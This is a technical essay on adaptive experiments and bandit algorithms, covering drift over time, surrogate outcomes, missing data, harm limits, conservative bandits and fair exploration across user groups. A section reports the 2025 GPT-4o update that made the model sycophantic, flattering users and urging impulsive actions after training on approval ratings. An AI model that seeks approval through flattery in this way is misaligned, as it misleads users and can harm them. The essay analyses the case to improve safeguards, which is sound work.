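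Adaptive allocation makes a trend over time harder to detect. In a trial of 100 people with a 24-point trend, the model's estimate of the trend was statistically significant 40% of the time under equal allocation and 19% under the forward-planning rule. A team using that rule and correcting for the trend only when it was significant would fail to correct for it about four times in five.

If the drift comes from a change in the participants, and the team has recorded the relevant characteristic, the team can adjust for that characteristic instead. Villar and colleagues compared three designs with this adjustment in a three-arm trial of 200 people.

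| Design | Power to detect the good arm | Average successes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 70% | 117 |
| Forward-planning rule | 37% | 135 |
| The same rule with a protected control | 77% | 126 |

The protected version beats equal allocation on both measures, so the downside of guarding against drift can be small when there are more than two arms.

Proschan and Evans object to relying on models at all, because nobody can be sure of having measured every relevant variable or chosen the right shape for the trend. They hold that a properly randomised trial should give valid answers without such assumptions. Simulations can't settle the question, since whoever writes the simulation chooses the trend and can give the model the right form. Comparing people within blocks is the better default because it needs no such assumption when drift affects all arms equally.

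### When the difference itself changes

The discussion so far assumes that drift raises or lowers all the arms equally. Drift can also change the difference between them, and then even a sound analysis may estimate the wrong quantity. Suppose that A is ten points better than B in the first period of the earlier example and ten points worse in the second. With 100 people in each period, the average difference across participants is zero. The block weights of 25 and 16 give A an advantage of 2.2 points, but only because the first block was split more evenly between the arms. Weighting the blocks by the number of people in them gives zero, though the estimate is less precise. Neither average shows that B is now the better arm for the next participant.

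Such changes are normal in products. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, give seasons, changes in who uses the product, and changes to the product itself as examples. For one experiment, they built a simulation from click records for five articles on Yahoo's front page. A different article became the most popular 11 times over 18 intervals.

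A new feature can also lose its effect as people get used to it. HeartSteps, a six-week study, sent people suggestions to be active at randomly chosen times and counted their steps over the next half hour. In Sahu and Wells' reanalysis, a suggestion raised the logarithm of the step count by 0.507 on the first day, and the effect shrank by about 0.018 a day. At that steady rate, it reached zero after about four weeks. Over the whole study, the effect averaged 0.13, which was not clearly different from zero. A team that looked only at the average would have missed both the strong early effect and its disappearance.

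In AI products, results can also drift when the company updates the underlying model. A prompt's past results come from the old model, and a different prompt may work better with the new one. Because the team knows the date of the update, it can start a new block then and either treat the old results as a weak prior or discard them.

### Judge each version over a whole week

Some drift follows a cycle. Suppose version A satisfies 60% of users on weekdays and 40% at weekends, while B satisfies 55% and 65%. If every day has equally many users, A satisfies 54% over the week and B 58%. An ordinary bandit that starts on Monday will tend to favour A by Friday, so it will have few people on B when the weekend starts.

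Qin and Russo (2022) propose deconfounded Thompson sampling for this situation in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*. The method estimates how well each arm does in each context, such as a day of the week or a user's country. It then averages those estimates, weighting each context by how common it is among all users, which the company can look up in its existing logs. Each arm's allocation probability is the chance that the arm is best on that average, regardless of today's context. On Friday in the example, the system has no weekend results yet, so it is still uncertain which version is better overall, and the system keeps giving people both.

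A contextual bandit would use the same information to show A on weekdays and B at weekends. Qin and Russo's method is for teams that want one stable version for everyone, such as a fixed home page layout.

In a simulated week-long experiment with 100 users a day, ordinary Thompson sampling often failed to collect the evidence needed to choose a good arm. So did a rule that corrected for context in the same way as deconfounded Thompson sampling but always picked the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Deconfounded Thompson sampling ended the week with a nearly optimal choice, as did an equal rotation and a rotation that dropped arms once they were unlikely to be best. The main advantage of deconfounded Thompson sampling over the two rotations was that users lost less during the week.

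Exploring on Monday can't show how an arm will do on Saturday, however many users are involved. Qin and Russo's bounds on the losses therefore depend on how much anyone could have learned from the contexts seen so far, rather than on the number of users. Their method assumes that the recorded contexts explain the drift. A team that doesn't know the cause can use time itself as the context, but it then has to state in advance how quickly it expects outcomes to change.

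### Forget old results

When outcomes change without a known pattern, the usual remedy is to drop old results or give them less weight. A sliding window keeps only the most recent results. In the two-period example, a window of 100 people would correctly show both arms at 50%. Discounting reduces the weight of old results gradually, for instance by multiplying all earlier counts by 0.99 before adding each new result. A result then counts half as much after 69 more participants, and the system never has more than about 100 participants' worth of evidence.

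A longer memory window reduces the error in estimates but includes more old results. With a window of 100 people split 90:10 and a success rate of 50%, the estimate for the smaller arm is typically off by about 16 percentage points. Sahu and Wells tested different window lengths in a simulation based on HeartSteps. With windows of up to seven days, the 95% intervals contained the current effect about 94% or 95% of the time. This fell to 91% with ten days and 86% with fourteen.

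Forgetting also makes a bandit return to arms it had abandoned. If A succeeds 70% of the time and all the results for B have faded back to a uniform prior, Thompson sampling assigns the next participant to B with a probability of about 0.30. This is useful if B has improved, but otherwise the system keeps assigning people to a worse arm just to relearn that it is worse.

### The price of knowing the current difference

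A system that has to track change must keep exploring, because an arm it has stopped using may become the better one. Clipping ensures that every arm keeps getting some participants.

Sahu and Wells worked out how much this costs an operator who wants an up-to-date confidence interval for the difference between each arm and a reference arm. If outcomes change no faster than a known speed, the extra regret is roughly proportional to

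(K / w²) × (1 + L / w).

K is the number of arms, w is the width of the interval, and L is the most that an arm's success rate could change over the whole experiment at that speed. The first factor accounts for measuring every arm once. The second is the number of times the results become too old and the operator has to measure again.

Suppose that a million people will use a product with two versions, both with success rates near 50% that could drift by up to 20 points in that time. The operator wants a 95% interval five points wide, which takes about 3,100 people on each version. Results go stale after about 250,000 users, so four rounds of measurement put some 12,300 people on the worse version. If that version is ten points worse, the users lose about 1,230 successes. An interval half as wide needs four times as many people per round and twice as many rounds, and the loss rises to about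 9,800 successes. (This is a rough calculation, and the formal guarantee would need more people.)

No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case, even if the same version is best throughout. An operator who only wants good outcomes, and doesn't need to know the difference between versions, can explore less, but drift still increases the unavoidable regret. With 1,000 times as many users over the same period, the unavoidable worst-case regret grows about 32-fold if outcomes are stable and about 100-fold if they drift steadily.

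Sahu and Wells propose a method that starts each period by giving every arm to a set number of people and then lets a bandit allocate the rest. A second version stops the measurements early when its forecasts of the outcomes prove accurate, which reduced the cost in their tests. Both versions must be given a limit on the speed of drift before they start. The data can't reliably supply that limit, because a system that rarely tries an arm can't rule out a brief change in it.

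### When a change is coming on a known date

Sometimes the operator knows that conditions will change and has to settle on one arm beforehand. Jiang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts*, give the example of GDPR, the European privacy law. Websites had two years' notice and could test new designs on some of their users, but the design that earned the most before the law took effect might become too costly afterwards.

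One paper studies an operator who can experiment on a fixed number of people and must then give everyone else a single arm, whose value may have changed by a predictable amount. The proposed method reserves part of the experiment for finding the arm that will be best after the change, and uses the rest to serve current participants well. The operator can choose the size of this reserve in advance. Adjusting it as results arrive doesn't improve the rate at which the worst-case loss grows.

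A simple calculation shows how large the reserve should be. Exploring with n people costs at most about n successes, and the remaining uncertainty costs M later users about M√(K/n). The two costs are equal when

n = K^(1/3) × M^(2/3).

With two arms and a million later users, n is about 12,600, or a little over 1% of them. This estimate leaves out constants, so only its order of magnitude means much. In Jiang and colleagues' analysis, an operator who can't experiment on roughly that many people should explore throughout. If fewer than about 38,000 of a million total users come after the change, an ordinary bandit already achieves the best worst-case rate.

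These results apply only if the operator can predict how the change will affect the value of each arm. The team could do this for a planned price rise on one of two models by measuring each model's usefulness now and subtracting the new cost. Jiang and colleagues find that predicting which arms will change places in the ranking matters more than predicting the exact size of the change. If an update alters a model's answers, the team can usually make neither prediction and would have to test the arms again once the new model is running.

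## Check the outcome that drives the allocation

The calculations so far assume that a recorded success is good for the participant. But a scheme often runs on a surrogate outcome, a quick or easily recorded measure used in place of the one that matters. If an arm that is worse for participants scores better on the surrogate, the scheme will assign more people to it.

Suppose 100,000 users each get one of two versions of a health assistant. Version A gets a click from 50% of its users and harms 3% of them, perhaps by persuading them not to see a doctor. Version B gets a click from 30% and harms 1%. The operator runs a bandit that optimizes for clicks and keeps the probability of assigning a user to either version between 0.1 and 0.9. It soon sends 90% of users to A.

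| Allocation | Clicks | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets B | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal allocation | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| 90% get A | 48,000 | 2,800 |
| Everyone gets A | 50,000 | 3,000 |

Correcting for bias or drift would not help, because A does get more clicks and the correction would only make the team more certain of it. A more efficient bandit would do more harm by assigning more people to A. Clipping, which usually keeps participants from the better arm, here protects 200 people from A.

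### When adapting is worse than not adapting

Let h be the share of users that each version harms, and s the share of users who get A. The number of people harmed is n[h_B + s(h_A − h_B)], so the difference from equal allocation is

n(s − ½)(h_A − h_B).

In the example, this is 100,000 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 800 people. If only harm counts, adaptive allocation is worse than equal allocation whenever it favours the more harmful arm.

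Clicks may be worth something too. If c is the share of users who click, each person moved from B to A adds c_A − c_B clicks and h_A − h_B harms on average. Adapting is then worse if one harm outweighs more than

(c_A − c_B) / (h_A − h_B)

clicks, which is ten in this case. The value of s doesn't appear in that ratio, so a milder rule does less damage but is still worse than an equal split.

Before the test, nobody knows whether the surrogate will pick the right arm. Suppose it does so with probability r. Adapting gains G on average when the surrogate is right and loses L when it is wrong. The average result is worse than equal allocation if

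r < L / (G + L).

When gains and losses are the same size, the surrogate only has to be right more than half the time. But if a correct ranking would spare 200 people and a wrong one would harm 800 more, the surrogate has to be right over 80% of the time.

### Why a good predictor can mislead

*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a guide for readers of medical trials, sets two requirements for a surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the outcome that matters to patients, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole net effect on that outcome. Surrogates often fail the second requirement because treatments can help or harm people in ways the surrogate doesn't measure.

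In the example above, an analyst who checked only whether clicking is correlated with less harm could approve clicks as the outcome. Suppose that A harms 2% of the people who click and 4% of those who don't, while B harms 0.3% and 1.3%. With either version, people who click fare better than people who don't, but A still harms three times as many people as B.

I-SPY 2 bases its allocation on whether any invasive cancer remains at surgery. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* reports that the trial helped establish this measure as a strong predictor of event-free survival, roughly the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. This correlation doesn't by itself show that a drug that clears more tumours will prolong more lives. That uncertainty matters less in I-SPY 2 than in most trials, because its purpose is to find drugs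 worth testing in larger ones.

The measure also leaves out side effects. For some tumour types, standard treatment now clears the cancer in 60% to 70% of patients but combines four or more drugs. The investigators have reorganised the trial, partly to look for treatments that work as well with less toxicity. An allocation rule based only on tumour clearance would not assign more patients to a treatment for being less toxic.

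Brain tumour trials have a harder problem because survival takes a long time to measure and scans can mislead. Some treatments make a tumour look as if it is growing when it isn't, and drugs that act on blood vessels can make one look smaller than it is. An adaptive rule that relied on scans could therefore assign patients to a drug that mainly improves how their tumours look. *Clinical trial design for primary brain tumors*, a 2026 review, advises caution about adaptive allocation when early measures are weak surrogates for survival or when outcomes arrive late.

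### Outcomes that arrive too late

The usual reason to accept a surrogate is delay. If people join steadily over a period T and each outcome takes time D to appear, a fraction D/T of them will have joined before the first result. The gain over equal allocation then can't exceed

(1 − D/T) × nd/2.

In the 654-person trial with success rates of 25% and 35%, adaptive allocation can produce at most about 33 extra successes when results are immediate. If recruitment takes a year, that maximum falls to 16 when outcomes take six months and to zero when they take a year or more.

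*Implementing response-adaptive designs when responses are missing* (Tackney and Villar, 2025) uses a trial of two apps for quitting smoking as its example. The trial recruited 2,415 people between May 2017 and September 2018, and its main outcome was whether participants were abstinent a year after joining. An adaptive version using that outcome would have assigned about 70% or more of participants before the first result arrived, leaving less than a third of the possible gain from adapting. Tackney and Villar therefore simulate a trial that adapts on an early report of seven-day abstinence. They assume that this report matches the one-year outcome perfectly, which simplifies the simulation but leaves out the risk that an early measure poorly predicts the final outcome.

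Delay can reduce the benefit to participants even when it hardly affects power. Robertson and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which power hardly changed as long as more than 60% of outcomes arrived before recruitment ended. But if recruitment is steady and 60% of outcomes arrive in time, 40% of people will have joined before the first result, so the scheme will have lost at least 40% of the possible gain. The simulations also covered urn rules and rules of the Hu–Zhang type, which move few people to the better arm even without delay.

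Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Group Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs with Delayed and Missing Responses*, analyse a rule that updates its allocation for each new group of patients, such as every week or month. They prove that the share of patients on each arm still settles at its target if very long delays are rare and the chance of a missing outcome doesn't depend on what the outcome was. Missing outcomes make the share vary more from trial to trial, with 25% higher variance if a fifth are missing on both arms. These results are for very large trials, and a share that eventually settles at its target may do little for the first few hundred people.

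Delay also affects the old argument about whether adapting is useful at all. Korn and Freidlin concluded that it has little or no benefit. In a closing section added to the letter by Zhu and colleagues, Villar identifies a quickly observable outcome as one of the assumptions behind that conclusion. With a slower outcome, the maximum benefit would be even smaller.

Gao, Hu and Ma, in *Response‐Adaptive Randomization Procedure in Clinical Trials with Surrogate Endpoints*, propose adapting allocation based on a surrogate outcome when few main outcomes will be known during recruitment, as in chronic diseases and public health emergencies. The fluoxetine trial mentioned earlier did this with a play-the-winner urn, and Wilson and colleagues found four trials that adapted on surrogates. *Response-adaptive randomization with imperfect intermediate endpoints* (*Clinical Trials*, 2026) describes response-adaptive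 randomization as controversial even when the primary outcome is known quickly, then considers diseases where that outcome requires long follow-up.

A rough calculation shows when a surrogate is better than waiting. If right and wrong rankings have equal stakes, an immediate surrogate gives an average of 2r − 1 times the gain from an immediate true outcome. Waiting for the true outcome gives at most 1 − D/T of the ceiling. If the two schemes are otherwise equally effective, the surrogate is better when

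r > 1 − D/(2T).

The surrogate has to be right more than 75% of the time when outcomes take half the recruitment period to arrive, and more than 50% of the time when they take the whole period. In the second case, equal allocation is also an option, and it is safer if a wrong ranking could do serious harm. According to *An Online Meta-Level Adaptive Design Framework with Targeted Learning Inference* (2024), most methods for evaluating surrogates don't account for the benefits and risks of using them to adapt an experiment.

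### Missing and wrongly recorded outcomes

Missing outcomes are a problem for the final analysis of both fixed and adaptive experiments. In an adaptive experiment, they also change which arm the next person gets.

The simplest response to missing outcomes is to ignore them. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, found that the effect of this depends on the allocation rule. Some rules add a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's success rate and pick the arm with the highest total. If an arm's results keep going missing, its success rate stays uncertain and its bonus stays high, so the rule keeps assigning people to it. With one such formula that they tested, if each arm has had 50 people and half the outcomes are missing on one of them, that arm's bonus is 58 points instead of 42. The extra 16 points don't reflect how well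 the arm works. Filling in each missing result at random, using the arm's success rate so far, reduced the problem.

Missing data is a worse problem when the outcome itself affects whether it goes missing. People who are still smoking may be less likely to answer a survey about smoking. In one of Tackney and Villar's simulations, both apps help 28% of people to stop, but among people who keep smoking, outcomes go missing more often for those given QuitGuide, the control app, than for those given iCanQuit, the new one.

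| | QuitGuide | iCanQuit |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 28% | 28% |
| Successes that go missing | 5% | 3% |
| Failures that go missing | 18% | 12% |
| Recorded rate, ignoring missing people | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| Recorded rate, counting missing people as smokers | 26.6% | 27.2% |

Thompson sampling favoured QuitGuide when it ignored people with missing outcomes and iCanQuit when it counted them as smokers. This harms nobody when the apps are equally good. When iCanQuit had the higher success rate, 28% against 21%, missing outcomes sometimes reduced the share of people who got it, but the worse app did not become the favourite in any of the settings tried. That seven-point difference is large compared with the distortions in the table, though, and many product tests look for much smaller ones. A user who gives up on an assistant after a bad answer may also never rate it.

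Recording errors are less dangerous if they affect all arms equally. If the system records 10% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8 points. The scheme still learns which arm is better, but more slowly.

Errors that differ between arms can reverse the ranking. Suppose version A of an assistant helps 60% of users and version B helps 65%. A's wrong answers sound more convincing, so 20% of the people it fails say it helped, compared with 5% for B. The recorded rates are then 68% for A and 67% for B, and with enough users a bandit will settle on A.

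### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

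OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and making higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

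Before launch, the offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the positive results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

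The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback helped to train the model, and an ordinary A/B test then measured how people reacted to it. No rule moved users towards the version that got more approval, so the test was not a bandit. A bandit using the same ratings would probably have moved users to the sycophantic model, because its ratings looked good.

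The evidence on the cause is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, released several changes together, and gave no figures for how much the thumbs ratings contributed. There is stronger evidence that the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to seek approval too much, because training and testing both relied on immediate approval.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should be a better measure, but it takes longer to collect, and someone who enjoys flattery may still be satisfied a month later. OpenAI also promised changes that address this more directly. It would test for sycophancy before launches, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, and try some models first with volunteers.

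### Learning from every reaction

Google's thumbnail bandit, described at the start, learns continuously from user reactions. It counts continued watching as a success, which gives some protection against thumbnails that lure people into videos they don't want.

Google also judged the system by "satisfied" clicks, a broader measure than the one driving the allocation. Using a separate measure is good practice, but this one still comes from behaviour in the app. A frame that drew people into videos they later regretted could score well on both measures. That risk may be acceptable for a cover image.

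It would be harder to accept in an assistant that gives personal advice and adapts continuously to thumbs ratings. OpenAI's testers could at least object when the company was deciding whether to launch, even though it overruled them. A system that changes with every reaction has no such decision point unless its operator schedules one.

### Limits on harm

The most direct safeguard is to record harm alongside the main outcome and stop using any arm whose harm exceeds a limit. The team has to define the harm and the limit before launch, or they will be tempted to excuse the harm when an arm does well on the main outcome.

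In the click example, an equal split needs about 1,530 people to detect the difference between 3% and 1% with 80% power. A 90:10 split needs about 2,580, because few people get B. If harm shows immediately, a check at that point would usually stop the bandit after it had harmed about 70 people instead of 2,800. (Repeated checks need a stricter threshold and somewhat more people.)

Rare harms are much harder to catch. If both rates were a hundred times lower, an equal split would need about 157,000 people, more than the whole test includes. For such harms, a team has to rely on testing before release and reading individual complaints.

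When a harm is slow to appear, the team should pause before adapting the allocation. If the harm takes a month to appear and 10,000 users arrive each day, the bandit will have assigned all 100,000 users before the first case appears. The team could instead split 2,000 users equally between the versions, give everyone else the current version for a month, and start adapting only if the harm check is clear.

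### Conservative bandits

A conservative bandit limits how far its results can fall below those of a default, such as the current version of a product. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), the guarantee is that at every time t,

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × the reward that the default would have earned.

With α at 0.1, a website trying new designs would lose no more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Such rules estimate rewards from data, so the guarantee generally holds only with a chosen high probability.

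*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that, under this rule, each use of the default adds to a budget that the system can later use for exploration. Suppose the default satisfies 70% of users and α is 0.1. Each user on the default adds 0.07 to the budget. Giving one user an untested arm could use up 0.63 in the worst case, so the system needs nine users on the default before it can try the new arm once. As evidence builds up that the new arm isn't useless, each further trial uses less of the budget.

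*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the guarantee to contextual bandits, including cases where the default's reward is not known in advance. The guarantee is harder to extend to systems where one action affects what happens next, as in a long conversation, because the loss from an action may not appear until later.

A limit on the total protects the group but not each person in it. After 9,000 people on the default, the system could give 1,000 people an arm that never works and stay within the same budget. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter limit, requiring the expected reward of every choice to be at least (1 − α) times the default's, which rules out giving anyone a useless arm. But a system can meet this limit with an untested arm only if it can predict the arm's performance from similar ones. These methods do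 so by assuming that reward is a linear function of an arm's features.

Neither kind of limit helps if the reward is a poor surrogate. In the click example, suppose B is the default. A gets more clicks than B, so a conservative bandit rewarded for clicks could give A to everyone without using any of its budget.

Changing the reward to "not harmed" isn't enough either, because the limit has to apply to the harm itself. B leaves 99% of users unharmed and A leaves 97%, so A easily meets a standard of 90% of B's result, even though it harms three times as many people. If the team accepts 10% more harm than under B, 1,100 people in 100,000 may be harmed instead of 1,000. Each user given A instead of B adds 0.02 harms on average, so at most 5,000 users may get A. To set the same limit on the unharmed share, α would have to be about 0.001.

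### Audit the outcome that matters

An audit checks later whether the quick measure favored the better arm. Once enough time has passed for the real outcome to appear, the team follows up a random sample of users from each arm and compares that outcome between the arms. It should sample the same number from each arm, because in the click example a simple random sample of all users would be 90% from A. About 770 completed follow-ups per arm would usually reveal the difference in harm. The team also has to keep trying to reach people who don't reply, since those who were harmed may be the ones who left.

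Past audits can also help estimate r, the chance that the surrogate picks the right arm. Suppose a company has audited 20 earlier tests, and clicks picked the better arm in 16 of them. The estimate of r is then 80%, but with so few tests the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If a wrong ranking does four times as much harm as a right one does good, r has to exceed 80%, and 20 tests are too few to show that it does. The company would do better to keep the allocation equal until it has audited more tests or found a better measure.

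## Find out which users bear the exploration in personalised systems

A scheme that optimises the right outcome and does well on average can still serve some groups of users badly. Most of the rules described so far are designed to find one arm that is best for everybody. A contextual bandit is designed to find the best arm for each kind of person, so it has to explore on each kind separately. If a kind is rare, the exploration is shared among fewer people, and each of them bears more of it.

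### How a contextual bandit chooses

Suppose a tutoring assistant can give a student a short explanation (arm A) or a worked example (arm B). It counts a success if the student solves the next problem. The system goes through five steps for each student.

1. It records the student's features, here a single score for prior knowledge.
2. It predicts the student's chance of success on each arm, using the features and results of earlier students who got that arm.
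3. It works out how uncertain each prediction is.
4. It chooses an arm, using both the predictions and the uncertainty.
5. It observes the result and updates the prediction formula for the arm it used.

LinUCB, a standard algorithm that Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, analyse, uses a linear formula for the predictions and picks the arm with the highest total after adding the uncertainty bonus described earlier. With one feature, the typical error of a prediction is

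σ√((1 + k²)/n),

where n is the number of earlier students on the arm, σ is the standard deviation of their outcomes, and k is how many standard deviations the new student's score is from the average.

The table compares two students with the same predictions. Arm A has had 900 students and arm B has had 100. σ is 0.5, and the bonus is twice the typical error.

| | Average student | Student with k = 3 |
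|---|---|---|
| Predicted success on A and B | 60% and 50% | 60% and 50% |
| Typical error on A and B | 1.7 and 5.0 points | 5.3 and 15.8 points |
| Prediction plus bonus on A and B | 63.3 and 60.0 | 70.5 and 81.6 |
| LinUCB's choice | A | B |
| Chance of B under Thompson sampling | 3% | 27% |

The unusual student gets B, the arm that looks worse, because the system has so little data on how B works for such students. If results kept matching the predictions, about 14 students like this one would get B before LinUCB switched to A. B may turn out to suit them, which would make the exploration worthwhile, but the benefit would go to later students with similar scores, and there may not be many.

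Clinical trialists call this approach, used in I-SPY 2, covariate-adjusted response-adaptive randomisation. A covariate is a recorded fact about a participant. The trial version always assigns treatments partly at random, whereas LinUCB gives the same arm to any two students who arrive at the same time with the same features. Its allocation probabilities are all 0 or 1, so inverse weighting can't correct its data.

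### A majority and a minority with different best arms

Suppose 9,000 of an assistant's 10,000 users belong to a majority group and 1,000 to a minority. Arm A succeeds with 60% of the majority and 50% of the minority. Arm B does the reverse.

A team could fit one model to everyone, ignoring the groups, or fit a separate model to each group. For each model in the table, the team tests the arms on equal numbers of people, then switches to the leading arm. Each test has the length that loses the fewest successes on average, which is 375 people per arm for the pooled model, 270 for the majority model and 100 for the minority model.

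| Scheme | Majority success rate | Minority success rate | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation throughout | 55.0% | 55.0% | 5,500 |
| One pooled model | 59.5% | 50.5% | 5,860 |
| Separate models | 59.6% | 58.4% | 5,949 |
| Perfect knowledge | 60.0% | 60.0% | 6,000 |

Compared with equal allocation, the pooled model produces 360 more successes in total but leaves the minority worse off. More data wouldn't help the minority, because A is the better arm for the population as a whole.

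Separate models fix that, but the minority then loses about 16 successes per 1,000 members compared with perfect knowledge, while the majority loses about 4. Learning is equally hard for both groups, but the minority has a ninth as many people to share the losses it causes.

Pooling is better for the minority when the same arm suits everyone. If A were 10 points better for both groups, the minority would lose about 4 successes in a pooled test, compared with 16 under its own model. So the minority gains about 12 successes from pooling when the groups share a best arm and loses about 79 when they don't. On these figures, it is better off with its own model if the chance that its best arm is different is more than 14%.

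Adding group membership as a feature gives the same protection only if the model allows the effect of membership to differ between arms. A model that lowers the minority's predicted success by the same amount on both arms would still assign everyone to A.

### When one group's presence changes another's results

Raghavan and colleagues found that a majority can also affect a minority when both groups agree about which arm is best. In their example, a navigation system sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one, but one in twenty can reach either.

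When the system serves everyone, LinUCB has far more data on the top bridge, so it gives the bottom one a larger bonus and sends the drivers who have a choice there. If the system served only the minority, LinUCB would have less data on the top bridge than on the bottom one and would send those drivers to the top instead. The majority's presence therefore harms these drivers if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom one is.

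No algorithm can reliably achieve the better of the two results. Raghavan and colleagues prove that when each bridge is equally likely to be the faster one, any algorithm's expected loss among minority drivers grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of drivers.

The proof concerns growth rates, and the harm in the example is tiny. The bridges' success rates differ by 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers, which is just too small to detect reliably. With a million drivers, the difference is a tenth of a percentage point. Only about 2,500 of them have a choice, so even if they all took the slower bridge, they would lose about 2.5 successes in total.

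Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, add that the harm is limited to the early period. If the difference between the bridges stays fixed while the number of drivers grows, the majority's presence can only help in the long run. The example shows that more data doesn't always help every group, but a pooled model is a greater risk for a product team.

### Learning without deliberate exploration

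The greedy rule never gives anyone an apparently worse arm for the sake of later users, but it can permanently stop using a good arm. Suppose two arms succeed 35% and 25% of the time, and the system tries each once. There is a 16% chance that the better arm fails and the worse one succeeds. The greedy rule then never tries the better arm again, because that arm's average is zero and the other's will always be higher.

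Variety among users can prevent this. If the arms suit different people, each arm keeps getting the people it seems to suit, and their results correct the formula. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that with two arms and enough variety, a greedy rule's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, the best possible rate. They also cite a 2018 comparison in which the greedy rule beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

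Their condition is demanding because each arm must look better for some varied set of people, whatever formula the system has reached so far. A model with a constant term breaks this condition, because it can rate one arm higher for everyone. In practice, one version of a product is often better for everyone.

Raghavan and colleagues show that variety in users' data can also remove the harm that one group's presence does to another. Under their assumptions, a greedy rule run on everybody keeps the minority's loss nearly as low as any algorithm could, whether that algorithm learned from everybody or only from the minority. They assume that one linear formula holds for both groups, that the system updates in large enough batches, and that every feature contains some independent random variation. The last assumption is reasonable for a test score, but much less so for a yes/no fact such as whether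 someone uses a screen reader.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, have since worked out exactly when greedy learning succeeds in problems with a finite list of possible success-rate patterns. It succeeds if knowing a worse arm's true success rate is always enough to show that the arm isn't the best. Otherwise, it has some chance of staying on a worse arm for ever. A team that knows two arms' success rates add up to 60%, for example, meets the condition for success, because learning that one arm succeeds 25% of the time reveals that the other succeeds 35% of the time.

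Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning with linear formulas works if users are varied enough and may fail if they aren't. With looser formulas, which assume only that similar people have similar results, greedy learning fails in almost every case. Even where it works, their upper limit on the total loss is inversely proportional to the share of the rarest kind of user, so if that share falls from 10% to 1%, the limit rises tenfold.

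Bastani and colleagues offer a compromise called Greedy-First. It starts greedily, keeps testing whether each arm is getting varied enough users, and explores only if the test fails. The team can also decide to drop the neglected arm at that point. A team worried about a small group should run the same check within that group, because variety among the majority can be enough to pass an overall test.

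### What different proposals count as fair

When exploration is unavoidable, someone has to decide how to divide it among users. Baek and Farias consider two groups that share an arm that is best for neither. Each group also has its own arm, which beats the shared one by 0.5 standard deviations of the outcome for the worse-off group and 0.7 for the better-off group. Users from at least one group have to try the shared arm often enough to rule it out. In the long run, each group's loss is its figure in the table times the logarithm of the number of users.

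| How the groups learn | Worse-off group's loss | Better-off group's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Together, with the lowest total loss | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Together, by Nash bargaining | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Minimising total loss puts all the exploration on the worse-off group, because that group loses less each time it tries the shared arm. Baek and Farias prove that this happens generally in their model. Under any rule that minimises total loss, the group whose best available arm is worst gains nothing from sharing data.

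They propose dividing exploration by Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the groups' gains over what each would get by learning alone. A group that gains nothing makes the product zero, so every group has to benefit where that is possible. In the example, the better-off group takes on about a quarter of the trials. In a simulation with 3,000 users, the total loss was 4.7% higher than under the rule that minimises it.

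Baek and Farias also applied both rules to records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They calculated the loss that three racial groups, labelled only by letters, would bear from learning which of three dose ranges suited each patient. Under the rule that minimises total loss, sharing data cut group B's loss by 93% but group C's by only 10%. Under the bargaining rule, the cuts were 66% and 31%, and total loss was 1% higher. These figures are long-run calculations from a fitted model, not results from patients, but they suggest that exploration can be made fairer with little increase in total loss.

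Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, extend the model to a limited number of users and aim instead to minimise the worst group's loss. Sharing data roughly halves the limit on that loss when four groups can all use the same arms, but doesn't help when they have no arms in common.

Their model gives every group one user per round, so it has no small groups. Baek and Farias allow groups of different sizes but count each group's total loss, so a division can satisfy their rule while each member of a small group loses far more than each member of a large one. And in both basic models, an arm works equally well for every group that can use it, which excludes the 90/10 example above. (The warfarin calculation does let the best dose vary with patients' features.)

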